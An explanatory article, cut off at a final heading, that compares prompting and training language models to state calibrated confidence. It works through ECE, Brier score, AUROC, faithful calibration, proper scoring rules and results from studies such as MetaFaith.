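# Training language models to express calibrated uncertainty compared with prompting them to do so

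## What calibrated expression is and how it is measured

A large language model's wrong answers tend to read as smoothly as its right ones, but an answer can also indicate how likely it is to be right. Calibration is how closely that indicated likelihood matches how often such answers are right. Developers can try to improve calibration by instructing a model to state how sure it is or by training it to do so.

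A language model asked for the lowest temperature ever recorded in Antarctica could reply with a flat assertion ("It was −89.2 °C"), a hedge ("I think it was somewhere near −89 °C") or an answer with a numerical confidence ("−89.2 °C, 80% confident"). *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (Shorinwa, Mei and colleagues, 2025) uses the same question to show how the stated confidence can be wrong. In its example, the model gives a definite answer and outputs "100% confident" when the user asks about its confidence, but the answer fails a fact check.

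The percentage is the easiest of these replies to check, but checking it takes many answers, because a single wrong answer at 80% doesn't show that the 80% was mistaken. If about 80 of every 100 answers the model gives at 80% are right, the model is calibrated at that level. Calibration is separate from accuracy. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, give the example of a model that always states 0.7 and is right 70% of the time. This model is perfectly calibrated, but its stated confidence doesn't help anyone tell which answers are right.

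Readers usually take a flat assertion as close to certain, even without a stated probability, so flat assertions are calibrated if nearly all of them are true. Chatbots' flat assertions often don't meet this standard. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) describes a March 2025 test in which the Columbia Journalism Review gave chatbots snippets of news articles and asked for details such as the headline, date and publisher. ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time, hedged in 7.5% of its responses and never declined to answer.

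Hedges are harder to score than numbers because they must first be translated into probabilities, and people disagree about what they mean. In the studies that Ulmer and colleagues review, speakers and listeners used "possible" for anything between 17% and 89%, with an average of 42%. Researchers can use average readings from surveys, or have another language model judge how confident a sentence sounds. They can also skip the translation and test whether strengthening phrases ("I am sure") appear with right answers and weakening phrases ("it might be") with wrong ones. Numbers need no translation, and 61% of the methods that Ulmer and colleagues review use them. The probability or certainty phrase that a model writes next to its answer is its *stated confidence*, which many papers call "verbalized confidence".

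To choose each piece of text, a model also computes a probability for every candidate. These internal probabilities can be well calibrated when the stated confidence is not, or the reverse. People who read the answer, and most software that acts on it, have only the text. Developers rarely publish calibration figures for either the internal probabilities or the stated confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results. They present this as an illustration and say they may have missed isolated cases.

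### Three measures on ten answers

The usual measures need a confidence for each answer and a mark of 1 if the answer is right or 0 if it is wrong. In an invented example with ten answers, the model states 90% confidence on five and gets four of them right. It states 60% on the other five and gets two right, so six of the ten are right overall.

**Expected calibration error (ECE)** is the average gap between confidence and accuracy over groups ("bins") of answers with similar confidence, with each group weighted by its size:

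ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Accuracy is 80% for the answers given at 90% confidence, a gap of 0.1, and 40% for those given at 60%, a gap of 0.2. Each group holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.15. The best possible ECE is zero. Both gaps here are overconfidence, but ECE does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence.

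**The Brier score**, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, is the mean squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. At 90% confidence, a right answer adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 to the total and a wrong one adds 0.9² = 0.81. At 60%, they add 0.16 and 0.36. For ten answers, with four right and one wrong at 90% and two right and three wrong at 60%, the total is 4 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.81 + 2 × 0.16 + 3 × 0.36 = 2.25, so the score is 0.225.

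**AUROC** (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that, when one right and one wrong answer are drawn at random, the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is the share of these bets won, with a tie counting as half. Confidence assigned at random would score 0.5 on average. The six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 12 pairs, the wrong answer has it in 2, and the two tie in 10, so the AUROC is (12 + 5) ÷ 24, or about 0.71.

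Now suppose a second model gives the same ten answers but states 60% confidence in each. All its answers fall in one group, where confidence and accuracy are both 60%, so its ECE is zero. Every pair is a tie, so its AUROC is 0.5. By ECE alone, it is the better calibrated of the two models, yet its stated confidence can't help a user decide which answers to look up. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) warn of the same problem in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, and therefore report AUROC beside ECE.

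| Confidence stated on the same ten answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on five, 60% on five | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.71 |
| 60% on all ten | 0 | 0.240 | 0.50 |
| 80% on the first five, 40% on the others | 0 | 0.200 | 0.71 |
| 95% on all ten | 0.35 | 0.363 | 0.50 |

The third row shows the first model after its confidences are lowered to match its accuracy. The ECE falls to zero, but the AUROC does not change because it depends only on the order of the confidences. Anyone with a set of graded answers can make this correction without changing the prompt or training the model. A method that lowers ECE without changing AUROC may therefore have only shifted the general level of confidence. A higher AUROC is a different kind of gain because it means the confidences better distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

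The Brier score responds to both faults. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, build on work by Murphy from 1973 that splits it into parts:

Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

Miscalibration is the squared gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, which averages 0.025 for the first model. Discrimination is the squared distance between each group's accuracy and the overall 60%, which averages 0.04. Uncertainty, which depends only on the questions, is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The first model therefore scores 0.025 − 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.225, and the second, whose first two terms are both zero, scores 0.24. The first model does better on this measure despite its worse ECE.

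The same reversal appears in real data. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, tested five small Qwen2.5 models. Each model stated its confidence by picking one of five labels, from "certain" to "no idea", which the researchers converted to fixed probabilities. They compared this stated confidence with the agreement among ten sampled answers to the same question. On the 842 questions where they had every signal, stated confidence had the lower ECE (0.037 against 0.070), but about half the discrimination (0.032 against 0.064) and a worse Brier score (0.171 against 0.147). Its ECE was low because it stayed close to the overall share of right answers, 28%.

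Their results also show how much ECE depends on the choice of bins. They trained a simple classifier (a probe) on the models' internal activations, and its ECE on the same answers was 0.034 with ten bins and 0.050 with fifteen. A difference of 0.01 or 0.02 between methods therefore means little unless the binning is the same. The models date from 2024 and have at most seven billion parameters, so the figures are a poor guide to current systems, but the sensitivity to binning comes from ECE itself and would affect any model.

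### Factual and faithful calibration

All these measures compare confidence with the facts. Agreement between the two is called *factual calibration*, which is what "calibration" usually means. *Faithful calibration* is agreement between the confidence a model expresses and its *intrinsic confidence*, meaning the model's own certainty, whether or not the answer is right. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) argued for this second standard in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*. They reasoned that a model equally likely to produce either of two contradictory answers should not flatly assert one of them.

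One faithfulness score compares a model's intrinsic confidence in a claim with how decisive its reply sounds. Intrinsic confidence is estimated by asking the model the same question 20 more times and taking the share of new answers that do not contradict the first. Decisiveness is the estimated probability that a reader would assign to the claim from the wording alone. The score is one minus the average gap between the two.

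A model can meet either standard and fail the other. Suppose a model answers ten questions twenty times each and never changes its answer to any of them, but three of its answers are errors that were common in its training text. Its intrinsic confidence is 100% on every question, and its accuracy is 70%. If it states all ten answers without hedging, it is perfectly faithful, but its ECE is 0.3. If it attaches "70% confident" to all ten, its ECE is zero, but it is unfaithful on every one because it expresses doubt about answers that never vary.

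*Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) offers some evidence that faithfulness, the match between a model's expressed and intrinsic confidence, does not necessarily track accuracy. In models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, faithfulness scores generally lay between 0.64 and 0.78 across tasks and stayed stable while accuracy varied. The scores also depended strongly on the method for estimating intrinsic confidence, which makes faithfulness figures from different papers hard to compare.

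Factual calibration seems more useful than faithful calibration to a reader deciding whether to believe an answer. Faithful calibration has the practical advantage that it can be measured without an answer key, and it can catch answers that would have come out differently on another try, but it doesn't protect against an error that the model repeats every time.

### Proper scoring rules

A developer training a model to state good probabilities needs a score that the model cannot improve by exaggerating. This problem first arose in weather forecasting, where Brier was the first to look for a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not "play", according to Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*. A *scoring rule* assigns a penalty to each pair of stated probability and outcome. It is *proper* if no stated probability has a lower expected penalty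 than the true one, and *strictly proper* if every other stated probability has a higher one.

The two best-known strictly proper rules are these, where c is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier rule: (c − y)²

Logarithmic rule: −log c if the answer is right, −log(1 − c) if it is wrong

For the Brier rule the proof takes two lines. Let p be the true chance that the answer is right. With probability p the penalty is (1 − c)², and with probability 1 − p it is c²:

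Expected penalty = p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c²

= (c − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term does not depend on c. The term before it is never negative and is zero only when c = p, so only the honest probability minimizes the average penalty. If the true chance is 70%, the average penalty is 0.21 for stating 70%, 0.25 for stating 90% and 0.30 for stating 100%.

Some penalties that look sensible lack this property. One is the plain distance between confidence and outcome, without the square. If the true chance is 70%, the average penalty is 0.42 for stating 70% but only 0.30 for stating 100%, so training on this score would push a model towards claiming certainty. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note a different flaw in ECE as a training target. A model can bring it to zero by stating its average accuracy on every question.

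The Brier and logarithmic rules both give the best expected score when stated confidence matches the true probability, but they penalize wrong answers differently. The Brier penalty never exceeds 1, while the logarithmic penalty has no upper limit, so a single wrong answer at 100% confidence makes the average infinite. Dimitriadis and colleagues show this with solar flare forecasts from 2016 and 2017. The Korean Space Weather Agency's forecasts had a slightly better Brier score than Trinity College Dublin's (0.184 against 0.193), but their logarithmic score was infinite, compared with 0.587 for Dublin's. A training score that uses the logarithmic rule therefore has to keep stated confidence away from exactly 0 and 100%, or cap the penalty.

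Developers can build such a rule into a model's training reward. Because the rule is proper, reporting the honest probability would earn the best expected reward, but whether training leads a model to do so has to be tested.

### Changing the prompt and changing the weights

Prompting changes a model's input but not its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output for a given text. A prompt can ask for a confidence number from 0 to 100, offer a list of phrases to choose from, or include a few sample answers with suitable hedges. Prompting requires no access to the weights, takes minutes to try, and can be undone by deleting the instruction.

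Training changes the model's weights, so the new behaviour can appear without special instructions. In *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), the model learns to reproduce example outputs, which in this case are answers with a stated confidence. Choosing that confidence is difficult because a graded answer is only right or wrong. One common solution is to sample many answers to each question and use the share that are correct. If 30 of 50 sampled answers are correct, the target for that question is "60%". Other developers take the target from the model's internal probabilities, or from how much its sampled answers agree with each other. Using agreement requires no answer key, but it teaches the model to report its own consistency, so it aims at faithful calibration more than factual calibration.

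In *reinforcement learning* (RL), the model generates its own outputs instead of copying examples. A program or another model scores them, and a weight update makes the high-scoring outputs more likely. In a widely used version, the model writes a group of responses to one question, and each response's score is compared with the group's average. Much of the recent progress in mathematical reasoning comes from *RL with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), in which the reward for a checked answer depends only on whether it is right. A wrong answer given with 99% confidence gets the same reward as one given with 10% confidence, so this reward does not favour accurate statements of confidence. Calibration methods add a second reward term that depends on both the confidence and the outcome. This kind of RL can only reinforce confidence levels that the model already writes at least occasionally, but SFT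 does not have this limit.

Most early research was on prompting. Of the 53 papers since 2022 that Ulmer and colleagues collected for their 2025 survey, 78% used prompting, 14% used SFT, and only a few used RL. Research on RL has grown quickly since then, and in September 2026 Wang and colleagues compared five RL methods for stated confidence. Developers can also combine these methods, for example by prompting a trained model or using SFT to prepare a model for RL.

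### Three questions for every comparison

Whether training is worthwhile depends on how much more it improves calibration than prompting the same model does, whether the improvement lasts, and how much the training costs.

Prompting and training should be compared on the same model because ECE depends partly on accuracy. A model that states 90% confidence in every answer and is right 60% of the time has an ECE of 0.3. A stronger model that also always states 90% but is right 80% of the time has an ECE of 0.1, although it is no better at expressing confidence. A prompted model from one paper and a trained model from another are therefore a poor comparison, even on the same questions. A fair test starts with two copies of the same model, prompts one, trains the other, and reports accuracy, ECE and a measure of discrimination for both.

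A gain in calibration may disappear *out-of-domain*, that is, on kinds of questions that were not in the training data, or it may depend on how the request is worded. Ghosh and colleagues asked their models for confidence in three formats: a number from 0 to 100, one of five labels, and a choice between answering and passing, with one point for a right answer, minus two for a wrong one and nothing for a pass. The rank correlations between formats ranged from −0.07 to 0.25, far below the 0.60 threshold for a stable signal that the researchers had set in advance. The number was 90 or higher in 13,121 of 15,000 responses, but in 26.8% of those cases the model passed when given the option. Under this scoring, passing makes sense only when the chance of being right is below two thirds, so when the model passed, at least one of the two responses misstated its confidence.

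Later training may also damage calibration, and developers rarely stop after teaching a model one skill. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite OpenAI's report on GPT-4 as evidence that instruction tuning and training on human preferences worsen calibration even when accuracy improves. That finding concerns models that were reasonably calibrated to begin with, and it is unclear whether a model explicitly trained to express confidence would lose its calibration in the same way.

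The most serious drawback would be a loss of accuracy, if learning to state confidence interfered with learning to solve the problem. Prompting a model to state a number adds a few words to each answer, but a method that samples 20 extra answers per question multiplies the computation needed for every use. Training requires graded questions and computation mostly in advance, after which the model can state its confidence in a single answer. A percentage after every sentence is also tiresome to read, and a model that hedges everything gives readers no more guidance than one that never hedges.

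## Asking chat models for a number: prompt formats compared

Researchers have mostly used four kinds of prompt that ask a model to state its confidence, and a fifth method that asks the same question repeatedly and counts how often the answers agree, without mentioning confidence. The table applies all five to the question "What is the longest river in France?", using invented prompts and replies modelled on the published ones.

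| Format | Sample prompt | Sample reply | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer plus percentage | Answer the question and state your confidence from 0 to 100. | Loire, 90 | 90% |
| Several guesses (top-k) | List your three likeliest answers, with a probability for each. | Loire 75%, Rhône 15%, Seine 10% | 75% |
| Reasoning first | Work through the question in steps, then state an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100. | The Loire is about 1,000 km long and the Rhône is shorter. Loire, 95 | 95% |
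| Certainty phrase | Answer, then pick the phrase that fits best: almost certain, likely, unlikely, no chance. | Loire, likely | The value assigned to "likely" |
| Repeated sampling | Answer the question. (Sent ten times.) | Loire eight times, Rhône twice | 80% |

*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) introduced the top-k prompt, which asks a model for k guesses and a probability for each. The guess with the highest probability becomes the model's answer, and that probability becomes its stated confidence. The idea came from psychology experiments in which people became less overconfident after considering alternative answers.

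Tian and colleagues converted certainty phrases into probabilities using either the values that 123 survey respondents assigned to each phrase or the model's accuracy on graded questions when it used that phrase. A prompt can also include a probability range beside each phrase. The prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) lists ten phrases, from "No chance" (0 to 0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9 to 1.0).

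Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) tested two more elaborate prompts in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*. Self-probing shows the model its own answer in a new chat and asks how likely that answer is to be correct. Multi-step prompting asks for the model's confidence in each step of a solution. The product of these is the overall confidence, so five steps at 95% each give 0.95⁵, or 77%.

All these prompts change the number the model writes, usually within a single response. Repeated sampling instead measures how much the model's answers vary, and it needs a full response for every vote.

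### Stated confidence in early chat models

Tian and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Llama-2-70B and confirmed that training on human preferences can damage a model's internal probabilities. They then tested whether chat models could state better probabilities. They gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 1, Claude 2 and Llama-2-70B-Chat 1,000 trivia questions (TriviaQA), 1,000 science exam questions (SciQ) and 817 questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA).

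Many chat models did not reveal their token probabilities, so the researchers estimated them by sampling ten answers to each question and taking the share that gave the most common one. Their baseline is therefore agreement among samples, although people often cite the study as a comparison with token probabilities. These are the ECE figures for GPT-4:

| Source of GPT-4's confidence | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
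|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among ten samples | 0.078 | 0.219 | 0.445 |
| One guess with a probability | 0.024 | 0.201 | 0.350 |
| Four guesses with probabilities | 0.041 | 0.056 | 0.198 |
| Certainty phrase, survey values | 0.051 | 0.148 | 0.241 |
| Certainty phrase, values fitted to graded answers | 0.056 | 0.028 | 0.082 |

Stated confidence had a lower ECE than agreement on all three datasets, but on SciQ the difference was small unless the prompt asked for several guesses. Fitting the phrase values to graded answers lowered the ECE much further on SciQ and TruthfulQA but did not improve the ranking of answers. The same kind of correction can be applied to other formats. For example, rescaling GPT-4's single-guess probabilities with one fitted number cut their ECE on SciQ from 0.201 to 0.084.

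The advantage was less consistent for Llama-2-70B-Chat. On TriviaQA, its ECE fell from 0.151 with agreement to 0.071 with a single stated probability, but its Brier score after rescaling worsened from 0.156 to 0.186. Claude 1 showed the same pattern on those questions. For both models, the stated probabilities were closer to actual accuracy on average but less useful for deciding which answers to trust.

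GPT-3.5 was better calibrated when it gave its answer and probability in a single short reply (ECE of 0.068 on TriviaQA and 0.234 on SciQ) than when it explained its thinking, answered, and then gave a probability in a second message (0.110 and 0.323). The two-message prompt without the explanation scored 0.131 and 0.340. These questions mostly test recall, so reasoning step by step may have added little.

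### High confidence under most prompts

Xiong and colleagues tested a wider range of tasks and reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They ran GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna on eight datasets, which included arithmetic, law and business ethics. When the prompt asked for an answer and a percentage, most of the stated values were between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five. Average ECE ranged from 0.52 for GPT-3 to 0.18 for GPT-4. GPT-4 also had the best average AUROC, but at 0.63 it was not far above the chance level of 0.5. Telling GPT-3.5 that it was "a cautious GPT" or "a confident GPT" barely changed its ECE (0.281 and 0.274, respectively).

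No prompt worked best for every model and dataset. Top-k did best overall on GPT-3.5, while self-probing gave the most consistent gains on GPT-4. The effects were uneven, as GPT-3.5's results on two of the datasets show. StrategyQA consists of yes-or-no questions that depend on unstated intermediate facts.

| Format (GPT-3.5) | StrategyQA: accuracy / ECE / AUROC | Business ethics: accuracy / ECE / AUROC |
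|---|---|---|
| Answer plus percentage | 65.8% / 0.26 / 0.53 | 67.0% / 0.23 / 0.55 |
| Reasoning first | 67.9% / 0.22 / 0.60 | 61.0% / 0.30 / 0.56 |
| Confidence multiplied over steps | 68.7% / 0.17 / 0.59 | 61.6% / 0.27 / 0.60 |
| Top-k | 61.3% / 0.14 / 0.61 | 67.0% / 0.12 / 0.73 |

Top-k had the best calibration figures on both datasets, but it lowered accuracy somewhat on StrategyQA. It lowered accuracy far more on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, because the prompt left no room for working. GPT-3.5 solved 22.8% of the GSM8K problems with the top-k prompt, 28% when asked for a plain percentage and 80.3% when asked to reason first.

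Reasoning first also cut the model's ECE on GSM8K from 0.66 to 0.10, but its AUROC fell from 0.65 to 0.55. ECE improved because accuracy rose closer to the stated confidence, which stayed high. In an extreme case, GPT-4 stated 100% confidence for every GSM8K answer and got 93.6% right, so its ECE was only 0.064 even though its confidence could not be used to tell which answers were wrong.

Counting how often several answers agreed separated right answers from wrong ones better than the model's stated confidence did. When GPT-3.5 answered each GSM8K question five times with reasoning, agreement gave an AUROC of 0.93, compared with 0.55 for the confidence stated in a single reasoned answer. The average AUROC over five datasets rose from 0.56 to 0.73, though it reached only 0.66 on law questions.

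Xiong and colleagues also combined the two signals by weighting each vote by its stated confidence:

Confidence = stated confidence of the samples that agree, added up ÷ stated confidence of all samples, added up

If three of five samples give the same answer with stated confidences of 90%, 80% and 90%, and the other two state 60% and 80%, weighting the samples by confidence gives that answer 260 ÷ 400, or 65%, while a plain count gives 60%. For GPT-3.5, this weighting lowered average ECE from 0.187 to 0.148 and raised AUROC from 0.730 to 0.745.

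### How both findings can hold

The two studies seem to contradict each other most directly on sampling. Tian and colleagues found that stated confidence usually beat agreement among sampled answers, while Xiong and colleagues found that agreement did better. Tian and colleagues sampled short answers without reasoning, and a chat model may repeat the same short answer every time whether or not it is right. Xiong and colleagues sampled answers after step-by-step reasoning, where agreement is probably more informative because a slip in one attempt leads to a different result.

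The studies also judged their results by different standards. GPT-4's ECE of 0.350 on TruthfulQA is an improvement on 0.445, which supports Tian and colleagues' claim, but it still reflects severe overconfidence, which is what Xiong and colleagues criticize. Tian and colleagues tested factual recall, mostly on strong chat models, while Xiong and colleagues included weaker models and harder kinds of reasoning. The ECE figures are not directly comparable either, because Tian and colleagues describe theirs as an average of squared gaps.

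Xiong and colleagues had GPT-3's actual token probabilities, which separated right from wrong answers somewhat better than its stated confidence did (AUROC of 0.605 against 0.522). *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) reports that the choice of measurement can change which signal looks better, even when the answers are identical. The 2023 finding in favour of stated confidence is therefore best read as applying to particular chat models on short factual questions.

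### Whether longer reasoning helps

Both studies predate reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought before they answer. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim et al., 2025) compared six such models, all built on 32-billion-parameter models, with their non-reasoning counterparts. The reasoning models were better calibrated on every measure in 33 of 36 comparisons. The exact count is doubtful because the published scores for two of the models, QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode, are identical to the third decimal, which looks like a copying error. The other models still support the pattern. On TriviaQA, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 had an ECE of 0.029 and an AUROC of 0.777, against 0.084 and 0.675 for its counterpart GLM-4, at nearly the same accuracy.

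Yoon and colleagues then edited the reasoning of another model, R1-Distill-Qwen, to find out which parts affected its calibration. Removing the passages where it explored alternatives and backtracked raised its ECE on TriviaQA from 0.042 to 0.161. Removing the passage where it assessed its own confidence raised the ECE only to 0.063.

Prompting can produce much of the same effect. After Yoon and colleagues added three examples of this exploratory reasoning to the prompt, the non-reasoning GLM-4's ECE on TriviaQA fell from 0.150 to 0.029 and its AUROC rose from 0.631 to 0.796. These scores match those of the trained GLM-Z1. The gains were smaller for the other two models, but all three improved on every calibration measure, so testing only a plain request for a percentage underestimates what prompting can do.

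Making a reasoning model think for longer is a less reliable way to improve calibration. When Yoon and colleagues appended "Wait" to make their models continue, calibration did not necessarily improve. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, found that the effect depends on whether the extra effort produces more right answers. They averaged results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model. On graduate-level science questions, moving from low to high effort raised accuracy by 10.8% and lowered ECE by 5.5%. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, accuracy rose slightly and ECE rose much more. On questions that the models got wrong at every effort level, ECE rose by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude.

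Mei and colleagues also compared four prompt formats (plain percentage, reasoning first, confidence at each step, and top-k) across four reasoning models and found little difference in calibration or accuracy. These models reason by default, so telling them to reason adds little. Rewording the request may also matter less in large models. In *Look It Up* (2025), confidence scores from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet under two phrasings correlated at 0.84 to 0.88. Mei and colleagues also gave the reasoning to a fresh copy of the model and asked it to find flaws before stating a confidence, which improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 but made Claude 3.7 Sonnet more overconfident.

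Results for newer models are mixed too. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), GPT-5's Brier score improved from 0.141 at low effort to 0.117 at standard effort, and was about the same at high effort (0.121). Some of that improvement could come from higher accuracy, which the Brier score also rewards. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) asked GPT-5, Claude and Gemini models for ranges instead of single probabilities. More effort produced wider ranges, but these were not significantly more likely to contain the true value.

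In some cases confidence grew without justification. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) collected Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidence before and after it solved logic problems. Solving them made its confidence worse on both measures, raising ECE from 0.341 to 0.472 and lowering AUROC from 0.767 to 0.695. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to predict how confident experts were in climate statements. The model's average overconfidence grew from 6% without a thinking budget to 21.3% with a budget of 384 tokens. This test measures agreement with expert judgement, so it is weaker evidence about a model's confidence in its own answers.

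Reasoning seems to help calibration most when it makes a model consider other answers, and further reasoning helps mainly when it also raises accuracy. Reasoning has not removed overconfidence from recent systems. In the question-answering audit *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence but was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated on the standard version and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried.

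### What the extra tokens buy

A percentage or certainty phrase adds only a few tokens to an answer, and top-k adds a short list. Asking the model to reason first adds a written explanation, which a reasoning model produces anyway. The main risk of the short formats is lower accuracy, since a prompt that forbids written reasoning can make a non-reasoning model fail problems it could otherwise solve.

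Repeated sampling costs the most. *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* (2026) reports that ten sampled answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro to a medical exam question cost about 2 cents at May 2026 prices. The expense becomes substantial for a service that answers millions of questions.

For reasoning models, a second sample may add very little. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.713 for one stated confidence in mathematics, against 0.705 for agreement between two samples. Combining the stated confidences from eight samples raised the AUROC to 0.814, but using eight samples in the sciences and humanities improved it by less than 0.05. Combining stated confidences this way is also not dependable. In *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025), weighting votes by stated confidence, with up to 16 samples, produced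 worse confidence scores than counting the votes.

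## Telling models to hedge in words: the MetaFaith study

Most of the prompts compared so far ask a model to give its confidence as a number. A developer can also tell a model to hedge in words, as people usually do when they are unsure, but it is difficult to get the model to hedge the answers that warrant it.

Yona and colleagues, who argued for faithful calibration as a separate standard, tested whether five GPT and Gemini models hedged in line with their own certainty. They used factual questions from PopQA, which covers many obscure people and works, and Natural Questions, which comes from real user queries. When simply asked for an answer, none of the models hedged, even on questions where repeated attempts gave conflicting answers.

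Instructing models to hedge when uncertain helped a little. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and always sounding certain scores about 0.5, Gemini Ultra rose from 0.54 to 0.70 on PopQA but only from 0.54 to 0.59 on Natural Questions. GPT-4 rose from 0.53 to 0.58 on PopQA and stayed at 0.57 on Natural Questions. Adding four sample answers raised GPT-4 to 0.63 on PopQA but lowered Gemini Ultra to 0.53. The models often hedged when their answers were consistent and didn't hedge when their answers changed from one attempt to the next.

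Those models are now old. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) tested hedging instructions much more broadly. The first version covered 16 models and 10 datasets, ranging from trivia to competition mathematics and unanswerable questions. The published version added GPT-5, GPT-5-Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

### How the cMFG score works

The score is based on the gap between how decisive a response sounds and the model's intrinsic confidence. In Liu and colleagues' version, a judge model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, splits each response into assertions and rates the decisiveness of each from 0 to 1. The intrinsic confidence for an assertion is the average over 20 further responses, each scored 1 if it supports the assertion, 0 if it contradicts it and 0.5 if it does neither.

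When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o-Mini who produced the Indian film *Yuva*, the answer was "A.R. Rahman." This single assertion has no hedge, so its decisiveness is 1.0. Of 20 further responses, eight also named Rahman, five named Mani Ratnam (a correct answer), and the rest named other people. Intrinsic confidence is therefore 8 ÷ 20 = 0.40, and faithfulness is 1 − |1.0 − 0.40| = 0.40. If the same wrong answer had given the odds as "about even", a phrase the judge rates at 0.55 on average, its faithfulness would have been 0.85.

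A plain average of these scores would overrate any model that is usually confident, because an unhedged answer counts as faithful when the model gives the same answer every time. Yona and colleagues therefore sort the answers into ten bands of intrinsic confidence (0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on), average the scores within each band, and then average the ten results. They call this *conditional mean faithful generation*, or cMFG. The *Yuva* answer counts only towards the band that starts at 0.4.

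For a model that always sounds certain, each answer's score equals its intrinsic confidence. The lowest band then averages about 0.05 and the highest about 0.95, which gives 0.5 overall. The same reasoning yields a score for any fixed level of decisiveness d that a model uses on every answer:

cMFG = 1 − (d² + (1 − d)²) ÷ 2

| Decisiveness of every answer | cMFG by this formula |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.50 |
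| 0.9 | 0.59 |
| 0.8 | 0.66 |
| 0.7 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 |

A model that attached "about even" to everything it wrote would thus score roughly 0.75, although its hedges would give a reader no information. Yona and colleagues treat 0.5 as the baseline for wording that doesn't depend on the model's confidence, and say that choosing the level of decisiveness at random also scores 0.5. That is true if the choice is between complete certainty and none, but levels drawn evenly from the whole range would score about 0.67. A score above 0.5 is therefore weak evidence that a model's hedges follow its confidence.

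### Plain instructions

Liu and colleagues tested four one-sentence instructions for the model: to convey any uncertainty "by precisely hedging this answer", to be faithful to its "GENUINE internal confidence", to express its confidence as a human would, and to rely only on its own perception.

Without an instruction, the 16 models in the first version had average cMFG scores between 0.36 and 0.54, and they often answered with decisiveness near 1 even when very unsure. With the best instruction for each dataset, the averages rose to between 0.50 and 0.62. In a regression on all 800 results (16 models, 10 datasets and 5 prompts, including the one without an instruction), the four instructions had almost equal effects, so the exact wording mattered little on average.

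The wording can still matter for a particular model, though no wording was best for every model. GPT-5, which was added to the study after that regression, averaged 0.46 without an instruction, 0.49 when told to hedge precisely and 0.62 when told to rely on its own perception.

The "best instruction" figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the best instruction for each model and dataset from the same noisy results they report, so the highest scores partly reflect luck. Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 0.61 this way, but none of the four instructions averaged more than 0.56 when used on every dataset. A developer who must choose one instruction in advance can expect a smaller gain.

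The models also showed little sign of hedging more where they were less sure. For each model, Liu and colleagues correlated average decisiveness with average confidence across datasets and prompts. Fifteen of the 16 correlations lay between −0.22 and 0.40. The exception, at 0.65, was a base version of Llama 3.1 without chat training.

MetaFaith next tested twelve additions to the "precisely hedging" instruction on five models and three sets of factual questions. Some were standard techniques, such as sample answers or step-by-step directions. Others were more fanciful. One prompt told the model to imagine itself as a light bulb that flickers when unsure, and another told the model that it had recently made an overconfident mistake and regretted it.

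The largest average gain for any model was about 0.08. Sample answers that also showed the reasoning behind each hedge were the most dependable strategy and raised all five models' averages by 0.02 to 0.08. Giving Gemini 2.0 Flash a shy personality lowered its score by 0.04, and asking Qwen2.5-7B to revise its answer in a second message lowered its score by 0.05. The researchers tried five to ten wordings of most strategies and kept the best, so even these modest gains were partly due to selection.

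### How MetaFaith writes its prompts

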